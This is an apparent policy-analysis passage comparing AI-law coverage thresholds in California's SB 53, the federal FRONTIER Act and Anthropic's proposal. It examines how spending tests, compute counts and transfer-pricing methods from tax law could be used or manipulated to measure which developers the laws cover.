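California's legislature knew that SB 53 left some developers out. The bill's findings accept that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. In June 2025, an expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 called thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics mostly undesirable and preferred training compute combined with other measures.

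### The FRONTIER Act's spending test

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, adds a spending test, which is a threshold on a developer's total spending on AI development over a period. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Their discussion draft from the month before had used a revenue threshold of $500 million, as Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call.

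Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's cosponsors, supported the change, arguing that tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" would spare smaller companies unnecessary paperwork (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has three levels of duties. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and must report serious incidents. A "large" frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department. A "very large" one must also hire a licensed organisation to continuously assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

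A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" over the preceding 36 months. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively. Developers must recalculate on the first day of each month.

Over three years, $1 billion in spending averages about $333 million a year, and $50 million in revenue averages less than $17 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would therefore cover some labs that SB 53's revenue test misses, such as one with $60 million in sales and $1.2 billion in spending. It would also exclude some developers that have the heavier duties under SB 53, such as one that earned $600 million last year and spent $700 million on development over three years.

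The revenue condition is hard to defend on Franklin's grounds. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI development is not a small innovator, so the condition protects only companies that spend heavily but earn little revenue. In the upper tier, a lab that had spent $12 billion would avoid the continuous assessment if its three-year revenue were $4 billion.

The long window also delays coverage of fast-growing companies. A lab that spends $100 million, $200 million and then $400 million in successive years has a total of $700 million, although its current spending is above the $333 million yearly average needed to reach the threshold. It would become a large developer during the fourth year.

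The bill's future is doubtful. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a cosponsor was pushing for a committee vote in September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan had a revised version by early December, but Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of it. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties in this area, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets. The revised version would not override stronger state laws. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the current session ends in early January 2027 will expire.

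### Other combinations

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly recommended rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that either have more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A Massachusetts bill uses similar tests.

| Law or proposal | Operations | Company test | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
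| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million **and** spending of at least $1 billion | 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $5 billion **and** spending of at least $10 billion | 36 months |
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million **or** AI research spending over $1 billion | Not given in the summary |

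Anthropic's proposal covers developers that exceed either a revenue threshold or a spending threshold, so it can include labs with few sales. This also makes manipulation harder, because a developer has to get below both thresholds to be exempt. However, counting only AI-related revenue requires a company such as Google to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI. SB 53 avoids that question by counting all revenue, but it then treats a large retailer's first AI model like the product of an established AI company.

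With the base run's settings and a price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost $14 million. Companies that meet Anthropic's spending test could easily afford that, so the spending test would usually decide whether the rules apply.

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked on AI in the White House, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies instead of individual models. They wrote that training compute was becoming a less reliable sign of what a model could do, and that annual spending on AI research could replace it. Ball's own draft federal law measures spending using recognised accounting rules. The FRONTIER Act deliberately doesn't rely on those rules, and its definition covers "amounts paid or incurred" whether a company expenses, capitalises, deducts or amortises them.

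### Buying the chips

The FRONTIER definition prevents developers from lowering their figures by assuming that their chips will last longer. Suppose a developer buys 20,000 chips for $40,000 each, or $800 million in total, and uses them only for training. It spends $500 million on everything else over each three-year period. Its FRONTIER total is $1.3 billion, so it is a large developer. Under ordinary depreciation, its three-year total would be $1.1 billion if it assumed the chips would last four years, and $900 million if it assumed six.

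But after 36 months, the purchase drops out of the window. The developer's total falls overnight from $1.3 billion to $500 million, although the same 20,000 chips may still be training frontier models. A developer that buys hardware in occasional large batches could move in and out of the law's scope without changing what it does. Accounting rules would avoid this problem because they would still charge part of the purchase cost to the fourth year.

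Because the definition includes costs "incurred", deferring payment doesn't lower the total. A developer that pays its supplier in notes has incurred the cost even if it hands over no cash for years. It is less clear when a prepayment counts. US tax law also uses the phrase "paid or incurred", and the taxpayer's accounting method determines which word applies. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify a method, so a developer that wants to reach the threshold later could argue that money it paid in December for next year's compute counts only next year. The gain is small, since the payment must eventually be included in a 36-month total.

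### Getting chips from an affiliate

A spending test on a whole corporate group ought to make internal prices irrelevant. Suppose a group's chip company makes 100,000 chips for $5,000 each and sells them to the group's AI lab for $12,000 each. The group has paid outsiders $500 million. The $1.2 billion the lab paid is a transfer price, which an accountant would cancel out when preparing the group's accounts.

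The FRONTIER Act adds up spending "collectively" but has no rule for cancelling internal sales. On a careless reading, both the $500 million and the $1.2 billion could count. A court would probably reject that reading, so the group would have $500 million in spending and no duties as a large developer unless its other spending is high. The group may be reporting that figure honestly, but it is less than half of what an independent lab would report for the same chips. The Act also leaves open whether the cost of designing the chips is part of AI development.

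The definition of "affiliate" makes matters worse. It covers entities that control, are controlled by, or are under common control with another entity "through an intermediary", whereas SB 53 also covers direct control. Under the literal FRONTIER wording, a chip supplier that a company owns directly is not its affiliate, but one owned through a holding company is. The lab's payments to a directly owned supplier would therefore count in full, and the group could set them at any level. Charging $7,000 a chip would reduce the $1.2 billion to $700 million.

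The omission is presumably a mistake. Adding "directly or" would fix it, but the definition still would not cover large investors that supply compute to developers they don't control. A discount from one of these investors lowers the developer's total, because the definition counts what the developer pays rather than the market price.

### Paying in shares

Compute paid for with warrants, like those in the $35 million example, probably counts as an amount "paid", because people can pay in property as well as cash. But the bill doesn't mention shares or set a date or method for valuing them. A developer that spent $950 million in cash and gave suppliers $80 million of warrants could therefore report either $950 million or $1.03 billion.

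Employees' shares may matter more. AI labs compete for researchers partly by offering large amounts of stock, and a company-wide spending test includes pay. A lab that gives 500 researchers $600,000 of shares each per year gives out $900 million of shares over 36 months. If its cash spending over that period is $700 million, how the test treats those shares determines whether the lab is a large developer.

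Ball's approach is better for shares and affiliates, because US accounting rules require companies to value shares they give to employees and suppliers, normally at the grant date, and group accounts cancel internal sales. The best spending test might use accounting rules for shares and affiliates but count hardware another way, because those rules let companies decide how long their hardware's useful life is.

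### What "attributable to" leaves open

Spending counts under the FRONTIER Act only if it is "attributable to" developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. Serving customers is not on the list, so a developer that uses one cluster for both kinds of work has to divide the cost. The bill has no method for doing so.

The cost "attributable" to training could mean every cost that training helps to cause, or only the cost that training adds. If a lab rents a cluster for $2.4 billion over three years and uses half the hours for training, dividing the rent by hours attributes $1.2 billion to training. The lab could instead argue that training only fills hours when the cluster would otherwise be idle, and so adds almost nothing to the cost.

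For chips that a developer owns, it is also unclear whether to attribute cost by their use so far or by their planned use. Suppose the developer from the earlier example plans to use its $800 million of chips for training for six months and then for serving customers for five and a half years. After the first six months, training accounts for all of the chips' use so far but only 8% of their planned use, so the attributable amount is $800 million by the first measure and about $67 million by the second. Since the law requires a new calculation every month, the first figure would shrink as the chips spent more time serving customers.

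Some work is hard to classify as either development or serving customers. During reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers for a grading system to score. This is technically the same operation as answering customers, but it is plainly training. It is harder to say whether a lab's AI agents count as "development" when they write code for its researchers, or when they write code for the sales department as well.

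Counting spending on security and evaluation gives labs near the threshold a reason to do less of both. A lab at $990 million could become a large developer by spending another $10 million on safety testing. Excluding those two categories would remove that disincentive and lower most developers' totals only a little.

The July bill gives a regulator little help with these questions. It requires regulations on safety frameworks, licensed assessors and modifications to models, but none on dividing costs. Large developers must register their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not their spending. A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the responsible office would also have no dedicated funding, while the June draft authorised $100 million a year for the agency then in charge.

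The regulator would at least know which developers to question, because every developer that releases a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on it, including developers that consider themselves too small for the higher tiers. SB 1047 required no such report from developers that priced their runs below its threshold.

### One run or the whole company

Epoch AI found in March 2026 that the final training runs of released models account for only a minority of compute spending on research. It had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development, and that most of the $5 billion went to experiments and other work outside the final runs.

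A per-run threshold therefore measures a small part of a developer's spending, and the developer decides where that part begins and ends. If final runs are a fifth of a lab's research compute, a lab that spends $500 million on research compute spends $100 million on final runs. It could get under a $100 million threshold by classifying a few early weeks of training as an experiment. That would not change a company-wide total, which includes both experiments and final runs.

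Counting staff also makes the total less sensitive to the price of compute. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models. If compute is 60% of a developer's spending, a 20% lower compute price reduces the total by 12%, which is still enough to bring a developer from $1.1 billion to $968 million.

A company-wide test is a weak guide to any particular model. A company may spend $1 billion on self-driving cars and recommendation systems and then train one modest language model. The operations threshold excludes most such companies, which is a good reason to keep it even in a law based on spending.

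### How developers can lower an operation count

Operation counts need no prices, allocation keys or useful lives. For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those, so this design can lower the operation count without a proportional loss of ability.

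*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four other ways to get more capability for less training compute. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, use one model to train another, expand a small trained model into a larger one, or let the finished model do more computing each time someone uses it.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act deal with the first of these by counting the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the original run's total. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations and calling the next 2 × 10^25 a separate project.

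Distillation, a form of reuse, is harder to handle. Suppose the 1-trillion-parameter model above writes 15 trillion tokens of training text for a new model with 100 billion parameters. Training the new model takes 9 × 10^24 operations. Writing the text takes roughly 2 operations per parameter per token, or another 3 × 10^25. The possible totals are:

| What counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the new model | 0.09 × 10^26 |
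| Also writing its training text | 0.39 × 10^26 |
| Also training the original model | 1.39 × 10^26 |

Only the last total is above 10^26. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for its AI Act generally count the compute a developer uses to generate training data, which corresponds to the middle row. Neither SB 53 nor the July FRONTIER text mentions compute used for this purpose. Counting the original model's training as well would be stricter, but a developer that distils another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute the original used.

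A developer that trained the original model itself gains less from distillation, because that model already makes it a frontier developer. The distilled model would still be exempt from the duties that apply to each frontier model. A developer that starts from someone else's model can use distillation to stay below the operations threshold, in which case neither its revenue nor its spending matters.

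As these techniques improve, dangerous abilities may appear in models trained with fewer operations, so a regulator would need to lower the threshold. The July FRONTIER text requires a review of the thresholds at least every two years to account for better algorithms and hardware, but the regulator may only raise them.

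## Comparables methods from transfer pricing, applied to compute

When a developer gets its compute from a sister company or an investor, a regulator has to estimate what unrelated companies would have agreed to pay for it. Tax authorities routinely make such estimates using five standard methods. All five can be used to price a training cluster, but they need different data and can give very different estimates.

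### Why tax law needs the arm's-length principle

Suppose a corporate group owns a cloud company in a country that taxes profits at 10% and an AI lab in a country that taxes them at 25%. The cloud company rents the lab the 70.2 million chip-hours for the base run. If it raises the price by $1 an hour, $70.2 million of profit moves from the lab to the cloud company. The group's total profit before tax stays the same, but its tax bill falls by about $10.5 million.

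The arm's-length principle removes this gain by taxing each company as if it had charged or paid the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on. The standard guide is the Transfer Pricing Guidelines of the OECD (2022), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's main argument for the principle is that a company inside a group should pay about as much tax as an independent competitor doing the same business. A shared standard also makes it less likely that two countries will pick different prices and tax the same profit twice. Many tax treaties contain the principle, and PwC's *2025 OECD Model Convention Updates on Transfer Pricing Aspects* reports that the OECD's latest model treaty explicitly ties profit adjustments to the Guidelines.

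The US transfer pricing rules are in the regulations under section 482 of the tax code. Under *§ 1.482-1 Allocation of income and deductions among taxpayers* (eCFR), officials may correct a company's income even if it never meant to avoid tax. Regulators enforcing a compute threshold would need the same power, since a developer can arrive at a misleading price through ordinary business decisions.

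Neither system has a strict ranking of methods. In the US, a company must use the method that gives the most reliable result in its case. Reliability depends mainly on how closely the comparison deals match the one being priced and how good the data is.

### Comparable uncontrolled price

This method compares the internal price with the price unrelated parties paid for the same thing. For a training cluster, that price is the rent per chip-hour. The best comparable would be a contract in which the group's cloud company rents a similar cluster to an outside lab. The next best would be a contract between two companies unrelated to the group.

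The US regulations generally treat this method as the most reliable when close comparables exist. SB 1047's "average market prices of cloud compute" was a crude version of it, because it used market prices without checking that the underlying deals were similar. That shortcut would fail for profits under the US tax rules, where an unadjusted industry average can't establish an arm's-length return.

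The method requires whole contracts, not just prices. Under the US rules, the relevant terms include the form of payment, volume, duration, credit terms and any other business between the buyer and seller. A contract at $1.30 an hour that also gave the provider warrants worth 50 cents an hour would therefore not count as a $1.30 comparable. A developer can check its own contracts for such terms but normally can't see other companies' contracts.

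Transaction size is the hardest thing to match. In one example from the eCFR, a manufacturer gives unrelated buyers 2% off orders of 20 units and 5% off orders of 100. If its parent company buys 60 at a time, a discount of 3.5% is reasonable, because 60 is halfway between the two. If the parent buys 1,000 at a time, simply extrapolating from those discounts is not allowed, and the discount needs a proper economic analysis. The base run's 20,000 chips need one too, because that quantity is far beyond any ordinary discount schedule.

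A company also can't rely on a sale to an outsider if a principal purpose of that sale was to establish a comparable price. The regulations give the example of a machinery maker that sells 95% of its inventory to its own distributor and the rest to an unrelated buyer, partly to justify the price it charges the distributor. Similarly, a cloud company couldn't cite its rental of 100 chips to a friendly startup at $1.30 if a principal purpose was to justify charging its own lab the same price, though that purpose could be hard to prove.

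AI companies often invest in their own customers, which further shrinks the supply of comparables. Bloomberg Government's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) reports that tax specialists think revenue agencies might start to ask whether the investor and customer are related for tax purposes. If they are, their contracts can't serve as evidence of what unrelated parties pay. Some of these contracts are among the few as large as a frontier training run.

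### The American rule on renting equipment

eCFR's *§ 1.482-2 Determination of taxable income in specific situations* sets the US rule for equipment that one affiliate lets another use. The arm's-length rent is what unrelated parties charged, or would have charged, for the same or similar property during the period of use. Relevant facts include the period and place of use, the owner's investment, the cost of maintenance and the property's condition.

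Adjusting prices for the property's condition is a drawback for a compute threshold. A four-year-old H100 rents for less than a new one, so tax law would rightly give it a lower price, but it performs the same operations and trains an equally powerful model.

The rule has a simpler formula for subleases. If the affiliate rents the equipment from an outsider, the arm's-length rent is the total it deducts for that equipment, including rent, repairs, utilities and management, with no profit added. Suppose a group's holding company rents the chips for the base run at $1.20 an hour, spends 10 cents an hour on power and management, and subleases them to its lab. The arm's-length rent is then $1.30 an hour, and the run costs $91 million.

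The formula doesn't apply if either affiliate regularly rents out that type of equipment to unrelated parties, or if the taxpayer shows that another rent is more appropriate. A group with a cloud business would therefore have to use the market rent. If that were $1.70, the same run on the same chips would cost $119 million. The distinction makes sense for tax, because a rental company normally expects a profit and a holding company may not, but there is no reason for a law about AI models to treat groups with and without a cloud business differently.

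Ordinary cloud contracts may fall outside the rental rule because US tax regulations generally treat access to hardware over a network as a service, which has its own pricing rules. The OECD is rewriting its chapter on services between companies in the same group and hopes to finish by 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Aims to Finalize New Intragroup Services Guidance by 2027* (2026). Financier Worldwide's *Transfer pricing* had anticipated OECD drafts on cloud services and data centre costs. According to EY's *OECD releases Public Consultation Document on Transfer Pricing Guidelines revision*, the draft on services keeps the existing general principles and adds many worked examples. It is therefore unlikely to produce a formula for pricing a chip-hour.

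### Quoted prices and pricing dates

For commodities such as metals or grain, the OECD lets companies use a quoted price instead of searching for individual contracts. The quote can come from an exchange, a recognised and transparent price-reporting agency, or a government agency that sets prices. Its suitability depends on whether unrelated companies in the industry widely and routinely use it when they negotiate. The US regulations have a similar provision, listed under "indirect evidence" of comparable transactions (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019).

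Compute doesn't meet the OECD's definition of a commodity, which covers only physical products. Even without that requirement, it would probably not qualify, because there is little public evidence that the parties to large compute contracts set their prices by a rental index. A quoted price would be much easier to defend if futures trading becomes common and long contracts start to refer to an index.

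The OECD has a rule for which date's quoted price to use. If the affiliates recorded a pricing date when they made the deal and then acted consistently with it, officials should accept that date. If there is no reliable record, officials may choose a date from the available evidence, such as the day the goods were shipped. The rule is meant to stop a company from waiting to see how prices move and then claiming it had agreed on the most favorable day.

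When rental prices move as fast as the B200's did in spring 2026, a developer that could choose the pricing date afterwards could choose which side of the threshold its training run fell on. SB 1047 fixed the date at the start of training, which is stricter than the OECD's approach because the parties can't choose another date. But the bill didn't require a record of when training started. A dated notice to the regulator before the run begins would provide that record.

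### Cost plus

The cost plus method starts with what the supplier spent and adds the mark-up that independent suppliers earn on similar work:

price = supplier's cost × (1 + mark-up)

For a cluster, the cost would cover the chips, network, power, building and staff, and the mark-up would be based on those of independent cloud companies. The method looks attractive when the chips have no rental market, such as those a developer designs for itself.

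Its weakness is that the mark-up magnifies any difference that accounting choices make to the cost. At an illustrative mark-up of 30%, the owner's cost of $107 million with a four-year chip life becomes a price of $139 million, and the cost of $74 million with a six-year life becomes $96 million. The gap grows from $33 million to $43 million, and the developer can still choose which side of the threshold to be on by choosing the chip life.

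Idle time has an even larger effect on cost. *Who Pays for Thinking* (2026) models an eight-chip server that sells for $285,000 and estimates a cost of about $2.40 per busy chip-hour, excluding most of the electricity. That assumes the chips are busy 70% of the time. The cost falls to $1.90 if they are busy 90% of the time and rises to $3.40 at 50%. At those rates, the base run's chip-hours would cost between $133 million and $239 million before any mark-up.

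An independent customer wouldn't pay a supplier more just because half the supplier's chips sat idle. The OECD makes this point about inefficient suppliers in general, and allows companies to use agreed standard costs instead of actual ones. A regulator could do the same by assuming, for example, that every cluster is busy 80% of the time.

The OECD's guidance can also be used to assess the claim that a run in quiet hours costs only its electricity. A price based only on the extra cost of producing the last units can be justified if the supplier couldn't have sold them for more. Relevant evidence includes the supplier's other sales, the share of its output involved, how long the arrangement lasts, and the analysis it relied on to conclude that there were no better buyers. A developer that occupied 20,000 chips for five months during a shortage would find it very difficult to show that it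 couldn't have sold that computing time for more.

The lab could lower the figure in two other ways. It could pay for the network directly, which would keep that expense out of the supplier's costs. Or it could own the chips and hire an affiliate only to run them. The OECD gives a similar example, in which a subsidiary assembles television sets from parts that its parent provides, and the cost base covers only the assembly. If running each chip costs 25 cents an hour and the mark-up is 10%, the affiliate's charge for the base run is $19 million. That is a valid transfer price, but it leaves out the cost of the chips, which is most of what a compute threshold is meant to measure.

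### Resale price

The resale price method starts with the price an outside buyer paid and subtracts the margin an independent reseller would normally keep.

Suppose one company in a group owns the chips and another rents them to outside customers at $2.00 an hour. If independent resellers keep 25% of the price, the owner's arm's-length price is $1.50. A lab that gets its chips directly from the owner might use that figure, which would put the cost of the base run at $105 million. If resellers keep 30%, the price is $1.40 and the run costs $98 million. A difference of five percentage points can therefore decide whether the law applies, so the method needs reliable data on resellers' margins. Those margins also depend on the services provided, since a reseller that guarantees uptime and employs support staff should keep more than one that only handles billing.

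Without outside rentals, there is almost no data for the resale price method. A lab uses its chip-hours to train a model rather than reselling them, and it sells access to the model months later, along with the work of its researchers. The OECD warns that a resale margin becomes harder to use when the buyer transforms the goods or waits a long time to sell them, and both apply here.

### Net margin, or comparable profits

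The OECD's transactional net margin method, which the US calls the comparable profits method, is based on profits instead of prices. It compares the operating profit of the simpler of two related companies, usually the one without valuable inventions of its own, with that of similar independent companies. For a training cluster, the simpler company would be the cloud company, and the measure would probably be profit as a share of assets, since the business consists mostly of chips and buildings.

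The method's great practical advantage is that tax authorities can find the data in published accounts. Profits are also less sensitive than prices to small differences between products. For example, two cloud companies might charge quite different rents because one includes storage, but earn similar returns.

The returns are still likely to vary a lot in such a young industry. Suppose independent cloud companies earn between 5% and 15% a year on the value of their assets. For a new $40,000 chip that lasts six years, is in use 80% of the time and costs 10 cents an hour to run, those returns imply rents of $1.34 to $1.91 an hour. The base run then costs between $94 million and $134 million, or between $127 million and $167 million if the chip lasts four years.

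Old equipment, borrowing, spare capacity and start-up costs all affect profits, so an unusual profit doesn't prove that anyone has set a false price. A new cloud company may lose money for years while it fills its data centres. The OECD doesn't automatically exclude loss-making companies as comparables, but it expects an investigation into whether their losses reflect normal business conditions.

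A more basic problem is that a normal profit doesn't show what one training run cost. Suppose the cloud company sells its lab equal numbers of hours for training at $1.30 and for serving customers at $2.10. The average is $1.70, which may give the company a normal profit, so a tax official would have no reason to object. The training run alone would still appear to cost $91 million. The OECD wants companies to separate activities where combining them would distort the comparison. Even so, the two charges may well offset each other for tax purposes, but they don't for a threshold on training compute.

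### Profit split

The profit split method applies when both companies contribute something valuable that has no close match elsewhere. An affiliate might design a custom chip while the lab develops the model that runs on it. Tax officials divide the joint business's total profit according to each side's contribution.

Suppose the chip affiliate spends $60 million on a run, the lab spends $240 million on everything else, and the model brings in $500 million. The joint profit is $200 million. If the chip affiliate is entitled to 20% of it, the arm's-length price of the compute is $100 million, which is the threshold. A 15% share makes the price $90 million, and a 25% share makes it $110 million.

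The contributions have no market price, so somebody has to estimate their value. Companies often use what each side spent on development, but according to the eCFR text, the cost of developing an invention may have little to do with its value.

This method can't be used for most AI laws anyway, because a developer needs to know before training whether it has to write a safety plan, and profits come afterwards, if at all. If the model in the example had earned only $300 million, there would have been no profit to divide and the method would have priced the compute at $60 million, even though poor sales don't make a model safer.

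### Adjustments that compute would need

Of the five methods, comparing prices directly fits the purpose best, because it produces a price per chip-hour without relying on the supplier's books. It works only if someone can correct for the differences between the contracts. The table lists the main differences. Its contract prices are invented, but the evidence on the size of the corrections is mostly real.

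| Difference | Possible adjustment | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip generation | Convert to a price per operation | $4.00 for a B200-hour becomes $1.76 for an H100-hour |
| Networking | Add the missing equipment | 18% on $1.00 of hardware turns $1.50 into $1.68 |
| Cluster size | Volume discount or scarcity premium | No reliable figure for 20,000 chips |
| Contract length | One seller's discount for committing | 37% off turns $2.70 on demand into $1.70 for a year |
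| Interruption risk | Ratio of on-demand to spot prices | A factor of 3.5 turns $1.10 into $3.85 |
| Region | One seller's regional price gap | 25% turns $1.60 into $2.00 |
| Date | Change in a price series | $1.45 in October 2025 becomes $2.00 in March 2026 |

Chip generation is fairly easy to correct for when chips have published speeds, although two chips may not achieve the same share of their peak speed. The networking figure comes from *Who Pays for Thinking*, which adds 18% to the server's price for networking and storage together. The 18% should apply only to the hardware part of the rent, not to power or profit.

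Contract length is hard to adjust for because public price lists mostly leave out the contracts a regulator would need to compare. *Agora* (2025) surveyed ten cloud providers and found a variety of billing and commitment terms, with the most detailed pricing for flexible, self-service offers. It also notes that price lists don't show how much customers spend on each kind of offer. A regulator might measure the discount for a one-year commitment and still know little about the discount for a five-year one.

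The figure for interruption risk is the most troubling. *Spotlight* (2026) reports that H100 prices at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June 2026 averaged $10.08 an hour on demand and $2.87 for spot capacity. That gap overstates the price of the interruption risk, since few large customers pay the on-demand list price.

Region matters less for training than for many other services, because a lab can often send the work wherever chips are available. US tax rules ordinarily call for comparables from the same market, which is defined by economic conditions and may include several countries. Under these rules, a supplier in a low-cost location doesn't necessarily keep the savings. If many competitors could move there, competition would lower prices and customers would get the savings.

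Sellers differ in ways the seven adjustments don't capture. *AquiLLM* (2026) reports that in September 2026, H100s rented on demand for about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist clouds and about $7 to $11 at the hyperscalers. Apart from the extras that hyperscalers include, some of that gap may be a premium customers pay to stay with a familiar provider, for which there is no price list.

Under both the US and OECD rules, an adjustment is worth making only if it makes the comparison more reliable. The OECD warns that a contract needing many large adjustments may not be comparable at all, and that sophisticated adjustments can create a false impression of science. Small choices that look harmless on their own can also add up. If a developer shades each of the seven adjustments down by 3%, the price falls by 19%, which lowers a rent of $1.70 to $1.37 and the cost of the base run from $119 million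 to $96 million.

### Nine contracts and one training run

Suppose a regulator has found nine contracts between unrelated companies and adjusted their prices as well as it can. In this invented example, the adjusted prices per H100-hour are $1.10, $1.25, $1.35, $1.50, $1.70, $1.95, $2.20, $2.60 and $3.90.

Tax authorities rarely expect a single right answer from data like this. The US rules accept the full range of results if the data are complete enough that the adjustments have probably removed every important difference. For the base run, that range would be $77 million to $274 million. If differences probably remain, as they would here, the rules normally narrow the range to the interquartile range, the middle half of the results.

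The bottom of that range is the lowest price with at least 25% of the nine prices at or below it. A quarter of nine is 2.25, so this is the third-lowest price, $1.35. The top is the lowest price with at least 75% at or below it, which is the seventh-lowest, $2.20. The median is the fifth, $1.70, and the mean is $1.95.

The base run therefore costs $95 million at the bottom of the range, $119 million at the median, $137 million at the mean and $154 million at the top. A developer that pays its affiliate $1.38 is inside the range, so a tax official would leave the price alone. The run then costs $97 million and the AI law doesn't apply. The law does apply to a competitor that pays $1.50 for an identical run, even though that price is also inside the range.

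Dropping one or two contracts changes the answer. When exactly 25% of the results are at or below a given price, the US method averages that price with the next higher one. It does the same for the median and the top of the range. The table applies this rule.

| Contracts used | Interquartile range | Base run across the range | At the median | At the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | $1.35–2.20 | $95–154 million | $119 million | $137 million |
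| Without $3.90 | $1.30–2.08 | $91–146 million | $112 million | $120 million |
| Without $3.90 and $2.60 | $1.25–1.95 | $88–137 million | $105 million | $111 million |
| Without $1.10 | $1.43–2.40 | $100–168 million | $128 million | $144 million |
| Without $1.10 and $1.25 | $1.50–2.60 | $105–183 million | $137 million | $152 million |

Without the $1.10 contract, the bottom of the range is $1.425 before rounding. Even at that price, the base run costs more than $100 million, by a margin of less than $100,000, so the developer has no acceptable price that avoids the law. Another common quartile formula, available in ordinary spreadsheet software, would put the bottom at $1.39 and the cost at $97 million.

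Both sides could find respectable reasons to exclude a contract from the comparison. The $3.90 buyer may have needed chips within a week. The $1.10 seller may have been going bankrupt, and the US regulations exclude liquidation sales because they aren't ordinary business. According to the OECD, a strange price justifies excluding a deal only if some difference in the circumstances makes it a bad comparison. But these private contracts are so complicated that someone who looks for a difference will usually find one.

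Adjusting a contract's price can change the result as much as dropping contracts. Suppose the $1.10 contract was for spot capacity and the regulator multiplied its price by the full factor of 3.5. The cheapest contract would become the second most expensive, at $3.85. The range would move to $1.50–$2.60 and the median to $1.95, the same as if the regulator had dropped the two cheapest contracts.

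Sets of comparables this small are not unusual. In one of the eCFR examples, officials begin with ten possible transactions and can use only four. The OECD describes two ways to build a list. One starts with deals that people in the industry know about, and the other starts with a large database and removes what doesn't fit. The OECD considers the database approach easier for others to repeat and check, but there is no public database of large compute contracts. A developer assessing its own compute would therefore have to start with deals it knew about, and it would know its own deals best.

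### A range is a poor answer to a yes-or-no question

Tax law can live with a range because the tax bill changes gradually with the price:

tax = tax rate × (revenue − other costs − chip-hours × price)

At the US federal rate of 21%, a one-cent change in the price of the base run's chip-hours changes the lab's tax by about $147,000. If the true price is $1.70 and the lab pays $1.60, the lab's tax is about $1.5 million too high, and the cloud company's tax is too low by a similar amount if it faces the same rate. Mistakes of that size are tolerable, and many will cancel out across thousands of companies.

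A one-cent difference in the hourly price can determine whether an AI law applies. At $1.43 an hour, the base run costs $100.4 million and every duty applies, but at $1.42 it costs $99.7 million and none do. A tax official who accepts any price in the range gives up some revenue at worst, while a regulator who does so lets the developer decide whether it has to follow the law.

A small difference in price can have a large effect in tax too. Under the US rules, officials accept a price inside the range but ordinarily adjust a price outside it to the median. With the nine contracts, they would leave a rent of $1.35 alone but could raise a rent of $1.34 to $1.70, adding about $25 million to the cloud company's income. The company would owe tax on the extra income, but it would remain within the tax system at either rent.

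The price range matters only for runs that would cost more than the threshold at some prices in the range and less at others. With the nine prices and a $100 million threshold, those are runs of 45 million to 74 million chip-hours. If the law also requires 10^26 operations, that excludes most of these runs in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, leaving only those between 1.00 and 1.06 × 10^26 operations. In 8-bit arithmetic, the doubtful runs span a much wider band, from about 1.3 to 2.1 × 10^26. At base-run size, the 8-bit version costs at most $77 million, so it is exempt at every price in the range.

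A law can address this by using the range's data to set a single point, such as the median, instead of accepting any price in the range. Both developers in the earlier example would then have to value their runs at $119 million, and neither could gain by arguing for a price at the bottom.

Tax law already does something similar in places. In the US, a price outside the range is usually adjusted to the median. The OECD has a simplified approach that fixes the return on sales for certain routine distributors, and RegFollower describes a tool that calculates this return from a few inputs. In 2023, Malaysia narrowed its range to the results between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles. For the nine contracts, that range would be $1.50 to $1.95 under the US method of calculating percentiles. The base run would then cost at least $105 million, so narrowing the range would be enough on its own to make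 the run subject to the regulation.

The Malaysian law firm LHAG stresses that the OECD's guidance allows the mean, a weighted average or another measure that suits the data, as well as the median. For a compute threshold, the median has a clear advantage because one odd contract barely affects it. If the most expensive of the nine contracts had cost $8.00 instead of $3.90, the mean would rise from $1.95 to $2.41 and the base run from $137 million to $169 million, but the median would stay at $1.70. A developer trying to bring the median below the $1.42 crossing price by dropping expensive contracts would have to drop four of the nine.

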